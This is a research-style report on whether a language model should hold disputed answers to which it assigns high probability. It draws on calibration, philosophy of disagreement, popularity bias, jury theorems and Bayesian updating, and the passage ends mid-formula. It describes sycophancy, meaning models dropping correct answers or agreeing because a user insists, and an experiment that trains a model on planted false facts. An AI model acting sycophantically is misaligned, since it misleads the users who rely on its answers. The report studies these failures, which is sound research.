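# Should a language model stand firm because its answer is probable? Protection from manipulation and the risk of entrenching majority error

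## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and generates its answers piece by piece. People ask such models factual questions and often dispute the answers. The model must then keep, change or qualify its answer. Most research on these disputes concerns one failure, dropping a correct answer merely because the user objected. A natural remedy is to have the model keep any disputed answer to which it assigns a high probability, a policy called likelihood-grounded steadfastness in this report. But that probability comes from text, which repeats old errors and goes out of date.

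### Four exchanges

Four invented exchanges show the problem. In the Moon case, a user asks who first walked on the Moon, gets the usual answer, and replies that NASA faked the landings in a studio. In the pharmacist case, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease. The model gives a figure, and the user replies that she is a hospital pharmacist, that the figure is for healthy kidneys, and that her patient should get half as much. In the minority-theory case, a researcher asks what causes a disease. The model names the cause that most papers give, and she replies that her group and a few others have data pointing elsewhere. In the recent-event case, a user asks who leads a country. The model gives a name, and the user replies that this person resigned yesterday.

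Suppose the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.97 in all four exchanges, and its developer has set a rule that the model keeps any disputed answer with a probability above 0.9. Because the rule depends only on that probability, the model stands firm in all four.

A sensible person would not. She would hold to the Moon landings. She would recheck the dose and very probably accept the correction, since the objection names a specific mistake and the stakes are high. On the disease she might go on calling the common view more likely while giving the rival theory a fair account. And she would admit that she had not seen today's news, which is the model's position too: its training text stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which that text contains little or nothing. What separates the cases is the grounds the user offers, what the user is in a position to know, how settled the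 question is and when the facts last changed. None of this is in the number 0.97. (Nor is it always easy to read off the message. Anyone can type "I am a pharmacist", and anyone can invent a resignation.)

### Answer probability, stated confidence and accuracy

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain:

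$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the text before the answer, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer $a$ in order. Each factor is the probability of one token given $q$ and the answer tokens before it. If a model splits "Canberra" into two tokens and assigns them 0.98 and 0.99, the answer probability is about 0.97. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities under this formula. Ten tokens at 0.97 each give only about 0.74. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$, to compare short and long answers on one scale.

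The condition "given $q$" matters because the text around a question can greatly change an answer's probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers were no truer in the second case, so a threshold of 0.9 means little until someone fixes the wording around the question. It also matters whether one reads the probability before or after the user objects, because the objection becomes part of the preceding text. Likelihood-grounded steadfastness makes most sense with the earlier reading, because the later one already reflects the user's pressure.

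Confidence stated in words is a different quantity from token probability. A researcher asks the model to rate its own answer, and the model generates the rating as text. One such prompt, reproduced in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), offers ten labels from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence, which need not match how often they are right when they do. That seems a bit too strong as a general claim, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which the stated confidence of chat models tracked correctness better than their token probabilities did. Stated confidence can also be used when token probabilities are unavailable. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding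 when a model should answer, but could not run the token-probability method on two of their three models because the commercial interface they had to use did not provide the necessary numbers.

A model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer text can move in opposite directions within one conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, over repeated user turns. Its stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy stayed flat, while the probability of its answer text often rose on the same turns. A report that a model was confident is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure used.

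Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a model answers correctly. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

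This matters for the four exchanges because a model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about recent changes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, 900 about settled matters and 100 about things that changed recently. (The figures are made up.) If 891 of the answers about settled matters and 59 of those about recent changes are right, the total is 950, so the model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level. Yet only 59% of its answers about recent changes are right. A developer could verify the model's calibration on ordinary test questions and still be badly wrong to trust a 0.95 in the recent-event case.

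Chat models probably do worse than this. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes their calibration worse, even where it raises accuracy. They also cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This bias is a problem for a rule about when to defer to users.

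How often an answer appears in text is also different from how likely it is to be true. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) draws this distinction when it describes an earlier test, which compared stated probabilities with how often each answer occurred in a body of text. A model could pass that test perfectly and still be wrong wherever most writers are wrong.

### Caving, correction, stubbornness and sycophancy

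Caving means abandoning a correct answer after a challenge. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, is told that this is completely false, apologises, and switches to Edinburgh. Correction means replacing a wrong answer with the right one after a challenge. The cave rate is the share of correct answers abandoned, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers corrected.

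The two rates have different denominators, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When it could reason at length before its final choice, the model caved on 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. About 660 of its initial answers were right and 340 were wrong, so it lost about 90 right answers and gained about 147, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. A study that counted only caving would have recorded the 90 losses and missed the overall improvement.

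Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Standing firm on probable answers would prevent this kind of loss. It is unclear how much of it remains in the strongest current models, because Lee tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Alnasser and colleagues put scripted challenges to 14 models and found that GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 40%. But they did not score whether the claims were right, so the 0.8% is not the rate at which GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers, and it could reflect either sound judgement or a refusal to change position. In the same data, an apology did not reliably show that a model had abandoned its claim, since 59% of replies with an explicit apology kept the original claim.

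Stubbornness means keeping a wrong answer against a challenge that gives good reason to change it. A model that keeps a wrong answer after a bare "Are you sure?" has failed to correct itself, but it is not stubborn, because nobody has given it a reason to change. If the same model repeats the wrong dose after being shown the pharmacist's explanation, it is stubborn. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses the term differently, counting a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer against a supplied passage that is deliberately counterfactual. That is a fair test of whether a model uses the text it is given, but as a measure of error about the world it penalizes correct answers, since a model that rejected a forged document would score badly.

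Sycophancy is agreeing with a user because the user holds a view, not because of evidence. The term describes why a model agrees, whereas caving describes what happened to a correct answer, so a model can be sycophantic without caving. For example, a model that tells the pharmacist she is right merely because she complained is sycophantic, even if it ends up with the correct dose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls the form of sycophancy that matters most here stance instability under pressure. A model shows it by reversing a correct or well-reasoned position when the user pushes back without new information, arguments or context.

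### Steadfast and conciliatory views of disagreement

Philosophers have long debated the human version of the problem, usually for epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge the matter. Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer should move one's belief towards theirs. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, say that someone who holds a claim with degree of belief $c_1$ and learns that a peer holds it at $c_2$ should adopt a new value significantly closer to $c_2$. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Each should now be much less sure, because at least one of them has made a mistake and neither has any independent reason to think it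 was the other. On the strictest version, the equal weight view, peers at 0.7 and 0.3 should both move to 0.5. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, describes a well-known problem with conciliationism, which is that it can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about conciliation itself. Elga proposes conciliating on many matters but not on that one. Critics have since declared the view dead, and Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends it against them.

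On steadfast views, one may rationally keep a belief after learning that a peer rejects it. Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, asks whether this can be right even when one has no discernible advantage over those who disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his arguments is that a peer's opinion is a product of the evidence, so counting both the opinion and the evidence counts the same thing twice. Other defenders appeal to insights one cannot fully share, or to a basic trust in one's own faculties. The replies are fairly strong. A forensic expert's reading of the evidence does seem to add something to the evidence, and if self-trust settled the matter, a novice could use it to dismiss an expert. Kelly is at least consistent, since he finds it unsettling that people he respects reject his thesis but denies that this is a good reason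 to doubt it.

Neither view fully applies to a chatbot. Both assume that each party knows roughly how reliable the other is, but a model may be talking to a conspiracy theorist or a hospital pharmacist and can judge only from the typed message. The best practical argument for steadfastness comes from philosophers of science, who, Cocchiaro and Trpin report, value stubborn researchers for keeping a field from settling too early on a false theory. Those researchers are often in the minority, whereas a model that holds to its most probable answer will more often be defending the majority view. In the minority-theory case, this argument therefore favours the researcher.

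### The two positions

The case for firmness starts from how easy it is to object. A user can repeat a claim twenty times, claim any profession, and start again in a new window. If insistence alone can move the model, its answers go to whoever argues longest, and people with an agenda have more patience than people with a passing question. The model's probabilities, by contrast, draw on a body of text that, for a matter like the Moon landings, condenses the work of a great many people who had no part in the dispute. They only have to be a better guide to truth than a stranger's unsupported word, and for the questions people ordinarily ask they very likely are. Tran found that the model abandoned many correct answers when the user supplied a plausible wrong one, whether or not the user also said that the model was mistaken. A firm model can still accept a real correction if the user gives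 a good reason for it.

The opposing argument is that the rule fails where users have most to contribute. The pharmacist, the researcher and the person who watched the news each know something that appears in few or no pages of the training text. The more one-sided the text, the more probable the model's answer and the more firmly it refuses to change it. Some of that one-sidedness isn't evidence, since a thousand pages copied from one source can raise an answer's probability without making it more likely to be true. Under a strict threshold, the model keeps the view with the most written about it, even when there is a better argument for the other side. Users then lose the means of noticing when that view is wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours strong but conditional deference to AI systems with an established advantage. It warns that uncritical deference makes it hard to recognise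 alternative perspectives or challenge embedded biases, and says users should be able to bring back relevant reasons the system missed. A model that answers every such reason by restating its view removes that remedy. The Moon case hardly needs the rule, because the user there has offered no evidence worth weighing.

Much of the dispute depends on two factual questions: how often people who contradict a high-probability answer are right, and whether a model can tell from the message when they are. Advocates of firmness need to show that high-probability answers survive false challenges, including long and skilful ones, and that firmness does little harm to users who have a sound correction. The case against firmness would be stronger if high-probability errors clustered in specialist, contested and recent matters, and if models kept those errors despite specific and correct objections.

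Many existing studies cannot distinguish a model that weighs each claim on its merits from one that never listens, because they test only false challenges, on which both get a perfect score. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) criticizes earlier work on models that yield to other models for this reason. That work proposed ways to make models resist but did not test how resistance affects them when the other models are right. Lee encountered this problem when he added a fixed vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, which was answering without reasoning first. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

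## What a high-probability answer says about the truth

An answer probability of 0.97 initially reflects, roughly, how often the training text states that answer. Other influences then change the probability, but they don't always move it closer to the truth.

### From repeated statements to a probability

In the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts the next token in an enormous number of passages. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that the tokens that really came next become a little more probable. Suppose 100 passages lead up to the name of a country's capital, and 97 of them name city A while three name city B. If the model assigns A a probability of $p$ and B the rest, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

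$$-[0.97 \log p + 0.03 \log(1-p)],$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.97$. With nothing else to go on, the model would settle on the split in the text. It would do so whether 97 geographers had each looked the matter up or one had looked it up and 96 people had copied her.

The adjustments shrink as an answer becomes more probable. A passage naming A raises the model's score for A in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for A, so the increase is about 17 times as large when $p$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.97.

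In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the remaining training text. After every training step they measured the probability of key phrases from those passages. The probability jumped when the model trained on a passage, then fell as it trained on other text. When a passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, the gains accumulated. This would explain why models learn rare facts poorly, since the gain from one appearance fades before the next.

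Chang and colleagues also compared exact copies with rewordings. Exact copies raised the probability more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two had about the same effect. Developers commonly delete exact duplicates from training text, and this result supports doing so. But the remaining pages still may not be independent. If fifty websites each rewrite the same news agency report, the filter may keep all fifty, and the model then trains on rewordings, which it forgets more slowly than exact copies.

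Repeating a false claim in training data makes a model more likely to believe it, but with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so the last 400 documents added only 0.04. Repetition has the same effect whether people repeat an error honestly or someone plants the copies on purpose.

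### Why the probability is not a simple count

Frequency in the training text strongly influences even what a model learns late. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained several models further on updated text and found that how often an entity had appeared in the earlier training text best predicted whether a model learned or kept new knowledge about it. Yet *LMEnt* (2025), which traces individual facts through a model's training, found that frequency alone does not determine what the model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training also seems to matter, and the wording of its mentions may too.

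Developers also choose the text. They remove pages they consider poor and may show the model a trusted collection several times, so an encyclopaedia can influence the model more than its page count would suggest. In the later training that produces an assistant, they reward answers that human raters approve or that pass automatic checks. This can move an answer's probability far from its frequency in the text, towards the truth if the raters can recognise it and otherwise towards what they believe. Reasoning also changes the probability. A model that works through 17 × 23 before answering can assign 391 a high probability even if that calculation hardly occurs in its training text. There is much less to work out when the question is where someone was born.

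Correct answers may also have an advantage because mistakes scatter. If half of all passages give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten errors, a model that reproduces those frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour the truth beyond this effect by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. The experiment measured the correct answer's share of the total probability of the correct answer and every possible error. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the truth on the main test.

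When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared (48.8%), and it stayed absent in models of up to about 3 billion parameters. When the false rule was also more common than the correct one, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the examples were wrong, and in 90% when 80% were. The correct answer did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design, so it is still unclear which errors models pick up. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Still, a popular misconception is much more like the consistent rule than like scattered slips, because everyone who holds it makes the same mistake.

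### Popular answers and confident errors

If probability partly follows familiarity, models should lean towards famous names even when these are wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 factual questions drawn from four existing collections. Each question has four options, and each option's popularity is measured by its Wikipedia page views. Each question has six versions, which keep the same right answer but change the other options. In one version, the wrong options are chosen at random. In another, called the popular trap, all three are better known than the right answer. For example, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was Marie de' Medici, whose page has fewer views.

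Abdallah and colleagues ran 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their headline figure is a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. It comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one of four collections in the popular trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one. The average over all 22 models on that collection was −0.86. With random wrong options, the average was −0.23. The trap figures overstate the problem, because even a model that guessed blindly would show a strong negative correlation there. Accuracy also barely changed, going from 31.2% with random wrong options to 31.1% in the trap for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 44.9% to 45.5% for Llama-3-8B. One explanation in the paper is that very famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

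Other results from the same experiment are better evidence of a pull toward popular options. In the trap, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options 66% of the time, compared with about 46% if it had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Llama-3-8B and three other models scored about 3 to 6 points lower when the wrong options were one very famous one and two moderately famous ones than when they were random. Larger commercial models did lose accuracy in the trap. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Both have successors now, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

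Likelihood-grounded steadfastness depends on whether the models' probabilities signaled these errors, and mostly they didn't. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Much of that fall comes from the design, which puts famous names mostly among the wrong options, but the models' confidence didn't reflect it. Standing firm only above a probability of 0.9 would have left most of these answers open to revision, but not all, since four models gave between 9% and 14% of their answers in the trap a probability above 0.95.

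In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models open-ended questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. Of the wrong answers given by ChatGPT (here GPT-3.5), roughly 40 to 70% named something more popular than the right answer. A wrong name picked without regard to fame would be more popular than the right one about half the time, so the lower end of that range doesn't indicate a pull towards fame. For films, the wrong answers were less well known than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21 language editions. ChatGPT's wrong answers clearly leaned towards popular names only for birthplaces, where the models were least accurate. The median there was 186 editions for wrong answers and 75 for right ones, and ChatGPT kept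 naming the same well-known cities.

Fame misled the models, and so did how often an answer appeared with the subject of the question. Between 20 and 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did, as might happen when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. For films and songs, ChatGPT was also more confident in a wrong answer the more often that answer appeared with the subject (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66), but for birthplaces there was almost no link. Ni and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that popularity causes overconfidence.

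Their study also gives good evidence for trusting frequency. ChatGPT's right answers about films appeared with the film in a median of nine articles, and its wrong answers in a median of two. Across the six models, this count alone separated right from wrong answers in about 88% of cases for films and 87% for songs, but only 62% for birthplaces. Combining it with the model's confidence raised the average success rate from 77.1% to 82.6%. So on ordinary questions, an answer that many documents connect with the subject is usually right, and the answer's probability reflects only part of that information.

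### When numbers are evidence

Why should frequency track truth at all? The standard answer is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, all are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody influences anybody else. Take 101 such people, each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

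$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

On average, about 61 people are right, and that number rarely falls to 50 by chance. The result changes completely depending on how people form their views.

| How the 101 people form their views | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Separately, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| All copy one person who is right 60% of the time | 60% |
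| About 20 copy each of five separate people, each right 60% of the time | 68% |
| Separately, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

With five originals, the majority is right if at least three of the five are, which has a probability of $0.6^5 + 5(0.6^4)(0.4) + 10(0.6^3)(0.4^2) \approx 0.68$, and the other 96 people don't change it. In the last row, most people get the question wrong in the same direction, so a larger crowd makes the majority less likely to be right.

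An observer usually knows how the votes split, and that changes the calculation. For independent voters who are each right with probability $p$, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of votes by which it won. A 51 to 50 result among people who are right 60% of the time is therefore worth no more than one person's opinion. Now go back to the 97 passages for city A and three for city B. If all 100 authors had checked separately, A would be practically certain. If the 97 go back to one author and the other three worked separately, the real score is three to one for B, and the chance that A is right is only about 31%. The text still favours A by 97 to 3, and so would a model that had fitted it perfectly.

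Most real dependence is partial. According to *Odds Law* (2026), $n$ voters whose votes have a correlation of $\gamma$ behave roughly like $n/(1+(n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. The table's five groups of copyists have an average correlation of about 0.19, for which the formula correctly gives five independent voters out of 101. Shared causes of error also limit how accurate a majority can be, however many people vote. If a faulty textbook misleads most people on one question in ten, the majority will be wrong on at least about one in ten.

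Asking several models does not solve the problem, because they have learned from much of the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel of nine was equivalent to only two independent votes. To separate shared blind spots from hard questions, it compared the panel's accuracy with that of simulated panels whose members erred independently on questions of the same difficulty. A developer who checks an answer with a probability of 0.97 against other models may therefore be counting the same error again.

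### Copies, followers and shared methods

Philosophers have debated whether an opinion counts for anything if it depends on someone else's. Elga and Kelly take opposite sides in the dispute about disagreement, but both hold that the number of people who share an opinion means little unless they reached it independently. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson choosing between two experts should count how many other experts side with each. He gives two examples against simply counting. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. In the other, someone hears a rumour from four people who all picked it up and passed it on uncritically. Neither the extra followers nor the extra tellers seem to make the claim more credible.

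Probability theory makes the point exact. Once we know that the guru believes a claim, the weight that a follower's agreement adds is

$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru believes it, claim true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru believes it, claim false})}.$$

A slavish follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities of agreement are 1 and their ratio is 1, which leaves the claim exactly as probable as before. A follower's agreement adds support only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

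Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless. He contends that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. The guru example is certainly open to doubt, because people choose whom to follow. If they tend to leave gurus with bad records, a large following is some evidence that a guru has a good record.

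Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he also sees an important truth behind Goldman's principle, which he illustrates with the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see the earlier choices. Suppose each person also has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and relies on it if the evidence is otherwise balanced. Once one option is two choices ahead, the next person does best to choose it too, even against her own clue. The same is true of everyone after her, so their choices add no new information. The crowd settles on the right option with a probability of $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2)$, or about 69%, however long the queue is, even though nobody in it is slavish or foolish. If 101 such people instead wrote down their clues before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

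Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further than Coady. Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, the source for her argument here, illustrates the issue with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth and Chad give another, and all three are equally good at logic, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can still count as evidence, despite appearances, depending on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working first, his agreement is evidence that the working is sound. If he only made sure that she was reliable, his agreement is still evidence of her reliability. If he copied blindly, he wasn't Anna's and Beth's equal as a thinker, so Lackey thinks no special principle about dependence is needed to discount his answer.

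This seems right about checking, and it rules out treating every repetition as worthless. A pharmacology textbook that takes a figure from an earlier one after looking up the original trial adds support for that figure. But Barnett has a good counterexample to the idea that dependence as such never matters. In it, millions of people tell a chick's sex by its strut, while Dawn alone goes by its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies their own correctly. When Dawn judges that a bird is female and the millions judge that it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions are as rational and accurate as Dawn, and none of them has copied anyone, but together they count as one opinion because they all use the same method.

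Barnett concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether one could have predicted it. If learning Beth's answer lets you predict Chad's with certainty, his adds nothing, and the less predictable his answer is, the more it can add. Training on text has no equivalent rule. Further copies of an answer affect the model less and less because the answer has already become probable. On Barnett's account, copies should not raise the answer's probability above what the original justifies, which may be 0.6.

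### Majorities that deserve weight

Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree have checked the claim separately, preferably by different methods, and would have reported a different result if they had found one. Sources are independent to the degree that they reached a claim without copying it from one another. Neither the number of pages that repeat a claim nor the probability a model assigns to it measures this independence.

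The Moon landings meet this standard very well. Laboratories in several countries have studied the rocks, and the Soviet Union had the means to follow the flights and a strong reason to expose a fake. Most of the many pages about the landings copy other pages, but the separate checks would be enough without them. The disease in the minority-theory case is harder to judge. If the many papers behind the common view used different patients and different methods, their agreement is strong evidence. If they all relied on the same test, they resemble the millions who watch the strut, and the researcher's few dissenting groups deserve far more weight than their share of the literature would suggest.

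With the pharmacist, the trouble need not be that anyone copied carelessly. A thousand pages may faithfully repeat a figure from one excellent trial in people with healthy kidneys, and her patient's kidneys are not healthy. Even a well-checked majority is evidence only on the question it checked. (The same goes for time: a thousand accurate pages about last year's leader don't tell anyone who governs today.)

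A model could in principle allow for this copying, since its training text also contains a lot about who copied what from whom. But models handle copying badly even when it is visible in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables, for example one from a civil registry and two from social media. The two social media tables came from different users in one version and from the same user in another, so that the second only repeated the first. This repetition shifted the models' preferences between sources. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect without fully restoring their original ranking of the sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) set reputable sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica against dubious ones such as Reddit. No model consistently trusted the reputable source, and GPT-4o often favoured whichever came last.

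## When holding firm raises accuracy

An objection to a model's answer is new evidence, so the answer's original probability is not enough to decide whether to keep the answer, even if that probability perfectly summarised everything written on the question. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the objection should count.

### How much an objection should count

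Suppose that only two answers are possible, the model's and the user's. Let $M$ mean that the model's answer is true, $U$ that the user's is true, and $C$ that the user makes this particular challenge. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid C)}{P(M \mid C)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid U)}{P(C \mid M)}.$$

After a user challenges an answer, the odds that the user's claim is true equal the odds before the challenge multiplied by the challenge's likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability that a user would make this challenge if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

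A model that is 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its own answer. A challenge with a likelihood ratio of 5 cuts the odds to 19 to 5, which leaves the model 79% sure. A ratio of 50 cuts them to 19 to 50, which leaves it 28% sure. The user's claim becomes more probable than the model's answer once the ratio exceeds 19.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 of them are right. Users raise a certain objection to 10% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, which makes 5 sound objections and 19 mistaken ones. The model's answer is right in 19 of the 24 disputes, or 79%. Now suppose the model is equally accurate, but users are more careful and raise the objection to only 0.2% of the right answers. There are still 5 sound objections but only about 2 mistaken ones, so the model's answer is right in 28% of the disputes.

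The calculation assumes good calibration. If answers to which a model assigns 95% probability are right only 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and a ratio of 5 against the answer lowers its probability to 37.5%. Starting from 95% instead gives 79%, so the model would keep an answer that is probably wrong.

So the answer probability supplies one factor, the odds before the challenge, and does even that properly only if the model is well calibrated. It contains nothing about the likelihood ratio, which depends on who makes such challenges and how often they are mistaken. In the Moon case, someone who believes that NASA faked the landings would say so whether or not it was true. The ratio is close to 1, and the model should stay about 97% sure. In the pharmacist case, few people would name that specific mistake about kidney patients unless it really was one. Odds at 0.97 are about 32 to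 1, so her correction should win if its ratio is above 32, or above 3 if such answers are really right only 75% of the time. (Estimating an expert's ratio is a hard problem in itself.)

A rule that keeps every answer with a probability above 0.9 doesn't account for the strength of the challenge. At 0.9, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1, so keeping it is the better bet only if the challenge is less than 9 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. At 0.99, the limit is 99. The rule loses no accuracy if challenges to probable answers never reach these limits, but that depends on users, so no property of the model can establish it.

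A user who would repeat an objection just as readily if it were false adds no evidence by repeating it, like the guru's slavish follower. If a model treated three identical messages as independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, it would multiply the ratios to get 125, and its confidence would fall from 95% to 13%. It should count the objection once, which would lower its confidence to 79%.

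When a question has more than two possible answers, the effect of an objection depends on whether the user proposes an alternative. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 70% and two alternatives 20% and 10%. A user says only that the answer is wrong, and users say this five times as often about wrong answers as about right ones. The probability of the model's answer then falls to 32%, and that of the likelier alternative rises to 45%, even though the user didn't mention it.

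Models follow this rule only in part. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence with each question. On science questions, genuine supporting text raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 67% to 84%. Irrelevant text lowered confidence to 0.71 and accuracy to 53%, though it should have had no effect. Text that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory raised accuracy to 85%, so GPT-3.5 apparently adopted answers from sources that had no good grounds for them. But both models stated more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, which suggests some sensitivity to the likelihood ratio.

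Kim and colleagues conclude that the models respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave after reading the evidence. On arithmetic problems, misleading text raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. If the model had switched to the misleading answer, a reader who trusted the text should also become more confident in that answer, according to Bayes' theorem. A better test would track the probability of one fixed answer before and after the model reads the evidence.

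### The break-even rule

A developer who can't measure likelihood ratios can still measure whether challenges make a model more or less accurate overall. Lee gives a simple rule for this. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the correction rate and $k$ the cave rate. Corrections can come only from the wrong answers and losses only from the right ones, so the change in accuracy is

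$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

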